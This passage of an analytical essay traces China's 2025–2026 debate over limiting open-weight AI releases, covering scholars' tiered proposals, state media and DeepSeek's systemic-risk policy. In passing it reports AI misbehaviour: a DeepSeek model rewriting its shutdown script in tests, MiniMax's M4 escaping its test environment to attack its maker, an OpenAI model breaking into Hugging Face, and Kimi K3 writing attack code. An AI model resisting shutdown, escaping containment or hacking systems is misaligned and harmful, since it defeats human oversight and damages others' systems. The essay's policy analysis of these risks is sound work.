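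Concern about safety also grew when the theory would predict a decline. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) described how warnings spread from scientists to senior officials in 2023 and 2024, when leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. After the Party called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, the People's Daily published an opinion article advocating research into "frontier safety technology". TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework that September. Version 2.0 may have continued a trend that began with ChatGPT. If so, the drafters were already willing to discuss danger, and R1 only added a new subject.

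### The record to late 2025

By the end of 2025, there was a stronger official warning about open models but no known national limit on publishing their weights. If pride had narrowed official debate, such warnings should have become rarer or milder after January. A new crackdown produced by confidence should have brought new government restrictions, perhaps including limits on releasing weights.

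Officials tightened some controls in other areas, but none of these steps affected the release of model weights. In March regulators adopted rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and hidden data in the file. The CAC planned digital IDs that would give the state more information about internet users and give companies less. Officials also watched DeepSeek's staff and investors more closely. The Carnegie Endowment reads these steps as early signs of the familiar impulse to control.

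The government held back in other areas. It revised the Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, but Concordia AI found that the revision created no new binding duties for AI developers and did not address the use of AI for cyberattacks. On 22 September TC260 published guidelines on how to classify and respond to AI security incidents, which are also useful mainly after something has gone wrong. Geopolitechs observed that the CAC had not rushed to issue binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and thought that academics were still debating AI governance intensely but had little influence on policy. Their lack of influence does not support the hypothesis that debate narrowed. Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept releasing open models.

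Sheehan and Singer can explain the absence of a crackdown by the weak economy. Investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, and local governments with large debts needed cheap models. But if Beijing tightens control when it is confident and puts growth first when the economy is weak, almost any policy in 2025 would have been consistent with the theory. They admit that this combination makes Beijing harder to predict. A fairer test will come if the economy recovers while Chinese AI remains strong.

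A simpler explanation fits the record at least as well, which is that open models became more capable and far more common, so the experts who update the list of risks every year added them. On this reading, officials were willing to describe the danger but had not decided what to do about it. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said much the same about AI safety as a whole, that the government had raised the subject but hadn't made up its mind.

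TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. It focuses more on AI agents and automated cyberattacks but still covers open source. The presenter of a television interview, reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that the new version sets out prohibited acts for people who download and use open models. These prohibitions apply only to users, and criminals can ignore them. The CAC official Wang Zhiwei told state media that China still lacked regular professional testing for backdoors in open-source components, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). TC260 had called for better assessment of flaws in open models a year earlier, in version 2.0.

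## The 2026 discussion of limiting open releases

In 2026 people in China publicly proposed that developers keep the weights of some models private. No prominent Chinese expert is known to have proposed this in 2024, before R1 came out. If pride in DeepSeek ever kept people from proposing this publicly, it had stopped doing so by May 2026, sixteen months after R1's release.

### Stronger models in America and China

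In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Shen (2026) reports in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* that only a select group of American organisations could use it. Some people warned that the model might also make biological weapons easier to develop.

Webster gives the usual Silicon Valley estimate that the best Chinese open models trailed the best American ones by about six months. Shen describes GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Zhipu, as the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot AI presented in July, beat every rival in blind tests of one kind of web programming.

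Webster also cites an American and British government analysis that rated recent Chinese models well below the top American ones at hacking. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or carry out attacks.

Xue Lan and others argued in 2024 that a determined attacker will succeed whether a model is open or closed. That argument became less convincing once models could find flaws that skilled people had missed for years, as Mythos did. Someone who favoured open release in 2024 could therefore have changed her mind by 2026 without any change in the political mood.

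### The commerce ministry's meetings

Officials were discussing limits in private by June. *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026), a Reuters report of 7 July, describes a month of meetings on whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, which were also attended by officials from the state planning agency and leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

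The Reuters report relies on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. Two of them said that the participants discussed limits on both closed models and more open ones. Only one mentioned a plan to make leaking or stealing AI technology an offence under the national security law, and the same person said that officials might restrict who can fund Chinese AI start-ups. Two said that the scope of the limits was still under discussion and that they might apply only to future models. Reuters could not find out when or whether the limits would take effect.

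The inclusion of closed models suggests that officials were worried about more than misuse, since a company can police misuse on its own servers. Barring all foreigners makes more sense if the aim is to stop rival countries from benefiting. Other steps that year had a similar purpose. In April the planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, and in June the government tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology. The travel restrictions on AI staff also fit this purpose, since officials chose people for their importance to national technology priorities, not just by job title, according to Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* (2026).

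Two of Potkin's sources said that Chinese officials were also deeply worried about Mythos and thought Washington might use it against China. Withholding Chinese weights would not reduce that threat, since the Americans already have Mythos. Zhou Hongyi of 360 concluded that China needed a Mythos of its own. Fear of Mythos is a reason to keep Chinese weights closed only if officials also worry that criminals or a hostile neighbour could obtain an equally strong Chinese model.

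### Proposals to keep some weights private

Legal scholars discussed limits more openly. In May the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on the regulation of open-source AI, and a court publication carried a summary. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file information with a regulator.
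- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed, or circulate only within a strictly controlled group.

Potkin attributes this scheme to the participants in general, but Cheung and Wang name Chen as its author. It was therefore probably one professor's idea and may not have had the whole roundtable's support.

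Gu Lingyun, another participant, worried that nobody can recall or trace published weights, but also saw them as infrastructure that matters for national sovereignty. A bank or ministry with its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever the supplier does, and can run it on secret data without an internet connection. The worry about recall and tracing is compatible with the sovereignty argument if the government restricts only a few dangerous models.

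Huang Li made the most direct proposal, in a 2026 article in the journal *Science and Technology Management Research*. According to Cheung and Wang, Huang wants a "negative list" of models whose developers may not publish the weights. The list would include any model that could help someone work out how to make components of chemical or biological weapons, or whose parameters could help someone find weaknesses in computer systems. The National Social Science Fund, a state body, supported the research.

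This is the strongest known call by a Chinese scholar for withholding weights. It goes beyond the negative list in the first Model AI Law, which required a permit but did not single out open release. But the part about computer systems might be too broad. The CAICT think tank obtained working attack code from open coding models in 2025, so a literal reading could ban many models of the kind that Alibaba and others have published for years. A workable rule would have to be based on how much a new model adds to what attackers can already do.

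Some of this thinking predates Mythos and even R1. Cheung and Wang name Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan among the supporters of tiered regulation, citing an article on open-source models that Zhou published in 2024 and another that Zhang co-wrote in 2025. In March 2024, Zhang was the first-named drafter of the proposal to exempt free open-source AI from the law entirely. If Cheung and Wang describe her later position correctly, she became more willing to attach conditions to openness in 2025, the year China was celebrating DeepSeek.

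Other scholars still wrote about open models mainly as a national asset. In June 2026 Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei explained China's choice of open weights as a strategy to spread Chinese technology, defend sovereignty and make up for the shortage of chips. Zhang Huibin has also argued for tiers, so such praise did not rule out support for limits. The abstract of *China's Open-source Large AI Models and the Global Digital Divide*, a Chinese journal article from the same year, lists conflicts over data, intellectual property and international rules as risks, but does not mention criminals retraining a model.

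### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference on 17 July, ten days after the Reuters report. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this to mean that China had chosen open weights regardless of the risks.

Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi offered four views on AI, and openness was only part of the first. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Near the end he called for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source comes from the 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters could not have had today's language models in mind. The pairing of openness with security is also familiar, since Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. Webster concludes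 that the government wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them.

Xi's speech was balanced enough that Chinese authors who oppose limits on open releases can cite him on open source, while those who want limits can cite him on risk. It contained no instruction to stop discussing the dangers of open models, and officials who wanted to end that discussion could easily have given him a less ambiguous text.

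On 27 July Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3, a day ahead of schedule. Webster points out that the government could have stopped the release, by law or other means, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable.

The speech also had a foreign audience. Xi criticised American curbs on sharing technology, as PBS's *China’s Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reports, and 29 countries signed up as founding members of a new World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang think the main thing China offers these countries is access to its models. China would therefore lose influence as well as customers if it banned open releases, and officials have to weigh that loss before they restrict anything.

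Analysts outside China disagree about what will happen. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen that China might follow the United States and find such models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, say that Beijing is converging on a tiered approach. Their evidence is the scholars' proposals, one state media commentary and the Reuters report, and they acknowledge that none of this has become law. The more cautious reading of Webster, at Stanford, fits the release of Kimi K3 better.

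Webster also suggests that a serious cyberattack, or a laboratory demonstration that a model can help make a new pathogen, would be more likely to change officials' minds than the prospect of dissidents using open models. He doubts that officials fear such use, since China already monitors its internet closely and Chinese models are trained to observe some political limits. Even after a cyberattack or pathogen demonstration, the government might require safer training data or stronger refusals before it banned publication.

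Several experts in China gave Webster another reason for the lack of urgency. They said American companies will probably build the most dangerous models first, so China can see what goes wrong in time to block its own releases. That works only if the harm appears quickly. If a Chinese open model matches an American one six months after the American release, but criminals need nine months from that release to learn to do serious damage, the Chinese weights will have been public for three months before anyone sees the danger. Officials can then do nothing about the copies already downloaded.

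### A state broadcaster's case for limits

On 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, an article by Yuyuan Tantian brought the argument for limits to a general audience. Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, and the article's title was about overcoming Western prejudice against open models.

Most of it is patriotic. It accuses the West of labelling open models a "security threat" to justify export controls and licensing, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compared large open models to nuclear weapons on sale in a shop. It also uses a recent incident to turn the accusation around. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models but kept running into obstacles, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished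 within hours.

The incident is a good example of how open models can help defenders. But if the commercial models hindered defenders by refusing to handle attack code, a model that refuses less will also be more useful to attackers.

The last part of the commentary comes close to arguing for caution. It says that China supports openness but does not want every capability to spread without conditions. An unnamed AI policy specialist proposes making basic abilities open, opening some frontier abilities only partly, and requiring access controls and safety tests for high-risk ones. The specialist also wants developers to check for dangerous abilities before release, and someone to take responsibility for modified versions afterwards.

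In the spring of 2025, commentators had described closed AI as a tool of foreign domination. In 2026, a state media account used similar language to defend Chinese open models, but also said that some abilities should not be freely available. It reconciled the two positions by objecting only to limits based on a model's nationality and accepting those based on what a model can do.

The commentary therefore supports part of the hypothesis about DeepSeek, because the author seems to have felt a need to defend China before discussing the risks. But the author still discussed them, and the patriotic opening may have helped the commentary reach people who would have ignored a law journal.

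### Lenient rules in the autumn

The formal measures that followed were milder than the proposals. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued guidance to judges on disputes involving AI. Yicai reports that developers who give away code modules for AI software, and openly explain their functions and safety risks, may escape liability if someone else uses the modules to infringe another person's rights. The court's researchers reasoned that such developers earn nothing from the licence and have little control over later users. The 2024 proposal had exempted open models for much the same reason, but the court added a duty to disclose risks.

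The rule concerns code and may not cover weights, which Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei stress are different from code. Still, it suggests that the country's highest court saw no need to make open-source developers nervous. Three and a half months after someone proposed at the court's own roundtable that the most sensitive technology be kept closed, the court was still mainly trying to encourage openness.

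The government took its first concrete step towards control on 16 October, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would exempt technology that is already public, through open release or in a paper, and put other open-source exports through a simplified licensing procedure. Companies would need no licence to let foreigners use a model through a website, an app or an API. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

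Exempting models that are already public is realistic, since a licence can't bring them back. The simplified licence matters more. If it applies to a controlled model that a company wants to publish for the first time, officials would decide before the release, when they can still prevent it. They might use the licence to test the model for dangerous abilities, or they might approve every application within a week. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

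The draft is the first known national proposal that could require official permission to release a Chinese model openly. It is also milder than anything Chen or Huang had in mind, because it treats openness as a reason for an easier procedure, while someone worried about misuse would want a stricter one for open models.

### Alibaba's engineer in Wuzhen

The plainest public statement of the risks came from a developer of open models, Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models. On 3 November 2026 he joined a main-stage panel at the World Internet Conference, which the government holds every year in Wuzhen and which had open source as its theme that year. A week later China Youth Daily, a national newspaper, reported that he said open models have extra safety problems compared with closed ones.

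He gave the familiar reasons that a developer cannot recall or repair a published model and that anyone with the weights can look for ways around its safeguards. Bengio had raised a similar concern with Fu Ying in Paris twenty-one months earlier. This time a senior Alibaba engineer raised it, at a government conference celebrating open source.

However, he opposed sorting models by ability and limiting access to the strongest, arguing that people may underestimate what a model can do. In a few years, better training methods might unlock abilities that nobody noticed at release. He preferred to look for solutions outside the model, such as laws and industry standards.

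His objection is good, but it may call for stricter tiers. Suppose regulators withhold any model that scores above 70 on a test of dangerous abilities. A model that scores 60 is released, and two years later somebody retrains it to reach 75. Regulators who expect gains of up to 15 points could set the limit at 55. The drawback is that more harmless models would stay closed, and nobody knows how large the gains will be. But if a developer can't tell what its model will be able to do later and can't take it back, it has reason to be careful before releasing it. Laws against misuse can deter a company or an ordinary criminal, but probably not a terrorist.

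A DeepSeek engineer on the same panel agreed that open release might make AI's safety problems bigger, Guangming Online reports.

Zhejiang Online, a news site in the province where DeepSeek is based, opened its report on the conference with the "DeepSeek moment" of January 2025 and then reported Liu's point that nobody can take an open model back. Its reporter evidently saw no difficulty in expressing national pride and reporting a specific risk of open weights in the same article. Xinhua's summary of the conference mentions Liu and the DeepSeek engineer, but reports them as saying only that openness prompts more thought about safety and governance. Xinhua had also left Bengio's warning out of its account of Fu's remarks in Paris, so the most official outlet was still softening the discussion, even though other state-run media were not.

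### Preventing harm, keeping technology and making money

People may want to restrict weights for quite different reasons, and only the first in this table is the kind of caution about risk that the hypothesis is about.

| Aim | Who should not have the weights | Paid access for foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Anyone who might misuse them, in China or abroad | Acceptable if the company watches for misuse |
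| Keeping technology from rivals | Foreign companies and governments | Doubtful, since rivals can learn from the answers |
| Earning revenue | Anyone who would otherwise pay | Welcome |

Huang's proposal belongs to the first row, because a recipe for a chemical weapon is as dangerous in China as in the United States. The commerce ministry's meetings fit the second row better. The October draft is harder to place. Officials who cared only about keeping technology from rivals would have little reason to favour open-source exports, which give foreigners the most technology. Leaving paid access unrestricted suits a government that wants to prevent misuse, but it equally suits Alibaba's commercial interests.

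Revenue also affected what companies did. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release the weights in full and managers who cared more about API income. Later that year Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, and Webster thinks the most likely reason was commercial. With Qwen 3.8 it resumed publishing the weights of its top models, but asked outside companies that run them for a share of their revenue. Neither decision is strong evidence of how dangerous Alibaba thought the models were.

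Commercial interest can also make a company play down the risks. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little. Most people, the engineer said, lack the computing power to threaten China's security with such a model, and the United States, which has it, also has better models. This argument is reasonable for foreign governments, but it leaves out criminal groups that can rent computers, and it covers only threats to China.

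### Growing danger or a safer way to speak?

People may have found it easier to urge caution about open weights because the models had become more dangerous, or because they could now present caution as a matter of national security. If the second explanation is right, pride in DeepSeek might still have kept people from raising concerns they couldn't justify on patriotic grounds.

Some evidence supports this. Chen's strictest tier is for technology that affects national security, and Huang's list is for models that pose national security risks, although the examples are weapons and hacking, which would worry people in any country. Yuyuan Tantian argued for limits while attacking Western critics. Under the commerce ministry, officials met companies to discuss foreign access, and the only person who described new criminal penalties linked them to the national security law.

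But Chinese authors have long used "national security" for almost any serious public danger, and Lu Chuanying applied it to existential risk from AI in February 2025. Using the term doesn't by itself show that an author needed it for protection. Mythos makes the two explanations harder to separate because it was both evidence of a greater danger and a potential American weapon. A Chinese scholar who became worried about it in April 2026 would have had both reasons to speak. Growing confidence in Chinese AI might also have made officials more willing to consider limits, as the theory of policy cycles predicts.

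Warnings with no patriotic framing are the best evidence for choosing between the explanations. TC260 warned in September 2025, seven months before Mythos, that open models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Liu's warning in Wuzhen, as the newspapers reported it, concerned the technical properties of open models and mentioned neither the United States nor national security. He worked for the Chinese company that publishes the most open models, and he was speaking at a conference devoted to praising them. The newspapers still printed his warning, which suggests that warnings about open weights did not need a patriotic justification in 2026.

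## What DeepSeek itself has said about risk

DeepSeek could discuss the risks of open weights with less fear of seeming disloyal than anyone else in China, because the success being celebrated was its own. It said almost nothing about those risks when it released R1 in January 2025. In September 2025 it acknowledged the most important one in a single sentence, and in December 2026 it published rules that could lead it to withhold the weights of its most capable models.

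### From R1's release to the *Nature* paper

The paper that came with R1 was about how to train a model to reason. DeepSeek's researchers mentioned a final round of training to make R1 more helpful and less harmful, which lowered its accuracy somewhat on a Chinese quiz because it now refused certain questions. They didn't discuss what someone might do with the weights or describe any safety measure specific to open release, though DeepSeek had joined the industry pledge to take "appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects four weeks earlier. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an academic study from April 2025, called it unsurprising that R1 often gave harmful answers, since it had not had extensive safety training.

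DeepSeek said a little more in early September 2025, when it published an explanation of how it trains its models. Chow reports in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the document warned users about "hallucination" and "abuse". DeepSeek also promised to keep to "an open-source approach" and said that people who understood its models could avoid the risks of improper use, which is advice for well-meaning users.

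On 17 September, *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which includes a short statement on ethics and safety. In it, R1's developers conceded that people can trick the model into producing dangerous content, such as a plan for making explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such a plan more workable. They added that a public model is "vulnerable to further fine-tuning that could compromise inherent safety protections". This is the basic argument for caution about open weights, but the developers did not discuss whether it should affect what DeepSeek releases.

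China's standards committee TC260 published a warning about malicious fine-tuning two days before *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper, which also warned about it. Journals take months to publish a paper, so DeepSeek's researchers probably wrote their warning without waiting for official permission. *Nature*'s reviewers may have asked for it.

Guo and colleagues also summarised DeepSeek's tests of R1, which used public and in-house questions, several languages and known tricks for getting past safeguards. They rated the safety of the model itself as moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rated it as superior when DeepSeek's risk control system was added. But anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave that system out, so only the moderate rating applies to the open weights, and it no longer applies once somebody retrains them.

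A later version of the original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains the same safety statement. An appendix calls it "a huge milestone" that an open model under the MIT License could match closed ones. DeepSeek's researchers evidently saw no conflict between being proud of open release and admitting its main danger. But both papers are in English and highly technical, so few Chinese newspaper readers will have seen the admission.

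That September, Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cited a South China Morning Post report that the company had privately tested its models for dangers to public safety and social stability. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and could not establish what the tests covered or when they took place. Chang and Hsiao think Beijing's caution about AI leads companies to keep such results confidential. If they are right, the public learned less about DeepSeek's models because officials were worried about risk, which is nearly the opposite of the hypothesis that pride in R1 kept people quiet.

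### Chen Deli's warning in Wuzhen

In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, took part in the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. It was the company's first major public appearance since R1 made it famous, according to TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*. Chen was asked about DeepSeek's open-source approach and what it had done for AI around the world. He was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He said AI would be a great help in the near term, might start to replace some jobs within five to ten years, and could take over most human work within ten to twenty. Technology companies would then have to act as "defenders" of society.

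Chen's warning was about jobs and social upheaval. A closed model can replace staff just as well as an open one, although a free model may make this cheaper. Chen had an obvious opportunity to discuss the risks of releasing weights but did not. He may have been avoiding the subject, or unemployment may have worried him more.

Still, he gave a gloomy forecast at a government conference while the government was promoting DeepSeek as a symbol of national strength. Nobody seems to have expected the company's staff to be optimistic about AI. At the same conference a year later, a colleague agreed that open release might worsen safety problems.

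### The policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek's fullest statement on risk is a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", posted on its website on 3 December 2026. In the opening lines, quoted in 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), the company writes that the most advanced general-purpose models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm. It then reaffirms its commitment to open weights. The Beijing News's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) reports that the policy is meant to manage the risks of open release while preserving its value, and that DeepSeek does not regard openness itself as the risk.

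The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers, and loss of control. For each, DeepSeek asks in order what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people may show no tendency to do so, as Liu Xiaojie (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai.

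DeepSeek approves its hosted service (the website and API) separately from the open weights, so a model can be approved for one and rejected for the other. The company can filter requests and answers on its own servers, but the filters don't come with the weights, so it has to test the model again without them before an open release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) cites a Concordia AI test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12 per cent of cases with the filters on and 40 per cent with them off. DeepSeek had itself commissioned an evaluation from Concordia AI.

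Next, for each danger separately, DeepSeek compares the candidate with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones, and places it in one of three tiers. It ignores the model's overall ranking. The conditions below come mainly from *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng Qian, 2026), an article for the technology site Zhidx.

| Tier | Dangerous ability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
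|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, test without filters, possible release in stages, approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No release unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin, and the committee approves |

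In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek considers who might misuse the model, in what setting, and what the model would enable them to do. It takes its red lines from version 2.0 of the risk framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The assessors must record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are, and how much the model adds to the existing danger, both alone and cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead, and can instead postpone the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

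The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who test a model must be independent of those who release it. DeepSeek also promises to state with every release which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish. However, the policy sets no numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin, so outsiders might learn that the company had found a margin but not how large it was.

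### How a new model would fare

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model in 2027 and rates the model's dangerous abilities from 0 to 100. These scores are only an illustration, because the real policy relies on expert judgement.

| Danger | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 50 | 70 | 55 | L2 |
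| Manipulation | 55 | 65 | 50 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 60 | 40 | L1 |

DeepSeek might soon offer this model through its website and API, where it can block requests for attack code and close the accounts of people who keep asking. The weights would stay private because of the cyberattack score, even though the other two scores are low. If the red-line analysis showed too small a margin, DeepSeek could train the model to be worse at hacking. A version that scored 70 would be in L2, and the committee could approve it. An attacker might still be able to train the skill back in, which is why the policy gives preference to safeguards that keep working after release.

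A model's tier also depends on how competing models score. Suppose DeepSeek keeps the original weights private, and nine months later the leading closed model scores 95 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek's model still scores 82 but is now in L2 for that danger. If a rival then publishes an open model that scores 85, DeepSeek's drops to L1 for cyberattacks. The weights would still need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but only because the model is rated L2 for chemical and biological weapons.

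The drop to L1 makes some sense, because criminals could already download the rival's stronger model. The drop from L3 to L2 is harder to defend. A stronger closed model helps criminals much less, since its owner can watch for misuse, so releasing DeepSeek's weights would add almost as much danger as before. A model in L2 still has to pass the red-line analysis, and the red lines don't depend on what competitors have done. The policy's strictness will therefore depend largely on DeepSeek's assessors.

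R1 became famous because it was open and seemed to match OpenAI's o1, then one of the best closed models. Under DeepSeek's new policy, an open model that matches the leading closed models in any of the four danger areas faces the strictest review. Matching closed models was a source of national pride in 2025, and DeepSeek now treats it as a reason for caution. R1 might well have passed the review, since good results in mathematics and programming do not show that a model can help with a weapon.

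### Reactions to the policy in China

The Chinese press covered the policy within hours and explained why it was needed. Liu Xiaojie told Yicai's readers that a developer loses much of its control over a model once the weights are public, and she doubted that AI companies would keep their voluntary promises when safety conflicted with commercial interests. Guancha, which had carried a column about open source and American tech power in February 2025, now asked how DeepSeek would rate its next important model and how much the public would be told. It reported that many developers feared DeepSeek would stop releasing open models, but noted that the company had promised to continue.

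On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek posted the document, Guancha noticed that it had disappeared from the company's website, though readers had saved copies. Guancha gave no reason for the removal. The reason could have been anything from a correction to an official complaint. It seems unlikely that the document was removed to suppress the policy, because a state newspaper praised the policy four days later.

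The policy may have had little to do with opinion in China. Guancha mentions that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, Anthropic had put off training its next model until January, and Alibaba and Tencent had promised to make their advanced models worse at cyberattacks. The four dangers DeepSeek names also closely resemble those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the policy may have been written partly for European regulators and customers.

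### Restraint as a national virtue

On 8 December, the state newspaper Global Times published *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), which presents the new caution of DeepSeek and the start-up MiniMax as responsible conduct. Ma writes that both companies have delayed releasing model weights, but she doesn't name any DeepSeek model whose weights were delayed.

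In MiniMax's own tests, its new model, M4, broke encryption schemes with no publicly known weakness and found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It also combined several flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company removed some abilities from the public version and said it would offer them only to a few approved research institutions in China. A foreign university is no more likely to misuse such a model than a Chinese one, so MiniMax or its regulators probably also wanted to keep the technology in China.

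Ma quotes Liu Wei, a professor at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who calls the change "not an abandonment of open sourcing, but stricter release thresholds". Liu says that constraints must accompany growing technical power. State media coverage was very different in early 2025, when the People's Daily was celebrating China's drive to innovate. That June, the newspaper ran an opinion article that attacked the "hegemonic" tactics of developed countries and presented open source as the answer to them. By December 2026, a Chinese company was praised in Global Times for keeping part of a model to itself.

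The suspicion of foreigners had hardly changed. Ma praises the Chinese companies for guarding against the dangers of open models but treats those dangers as hype when an American competitor raises them. She complains that some people "still hype so-called safety risks of open-source models", especially Chinese ones, and cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that the American industry should not pause AI development unless China did too. Liu Wei accuses such people of using safety as a weapon in a zero-sum contest. Ma's article links to a Global Times commentary that calls Amodei's appeal for a global slowdown self-interested.

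This looks more like a new approved line than an open argument. Ma quotes nobody who thinks the companies have done too little or who wanted all of M4. State media presented openness as a Chinese virtue in 2025, and Global Times presented restraint as one in 2026, so the coverage favored Chinese companies both times. A Chinese scholar who wants stricter rules can now quote Global Times in support, but one who agrees with Amodei would probably find it much harder to say so in that newspaper.

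But Global Times was joining a debate that had already begun. Before DeepSeek published its policy, Huang Li had proposed a list of models whose weights should stay private, and Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba had explained in Wuzhen why nobody can take an open model back. Yicai and Guancha also questioned whether the policy would work, which they would have had no reason to do if they were only passing on an official message. So far, though, no Chinese newspaper is known to have argued that a particular open Chinese model should have stayed closed.
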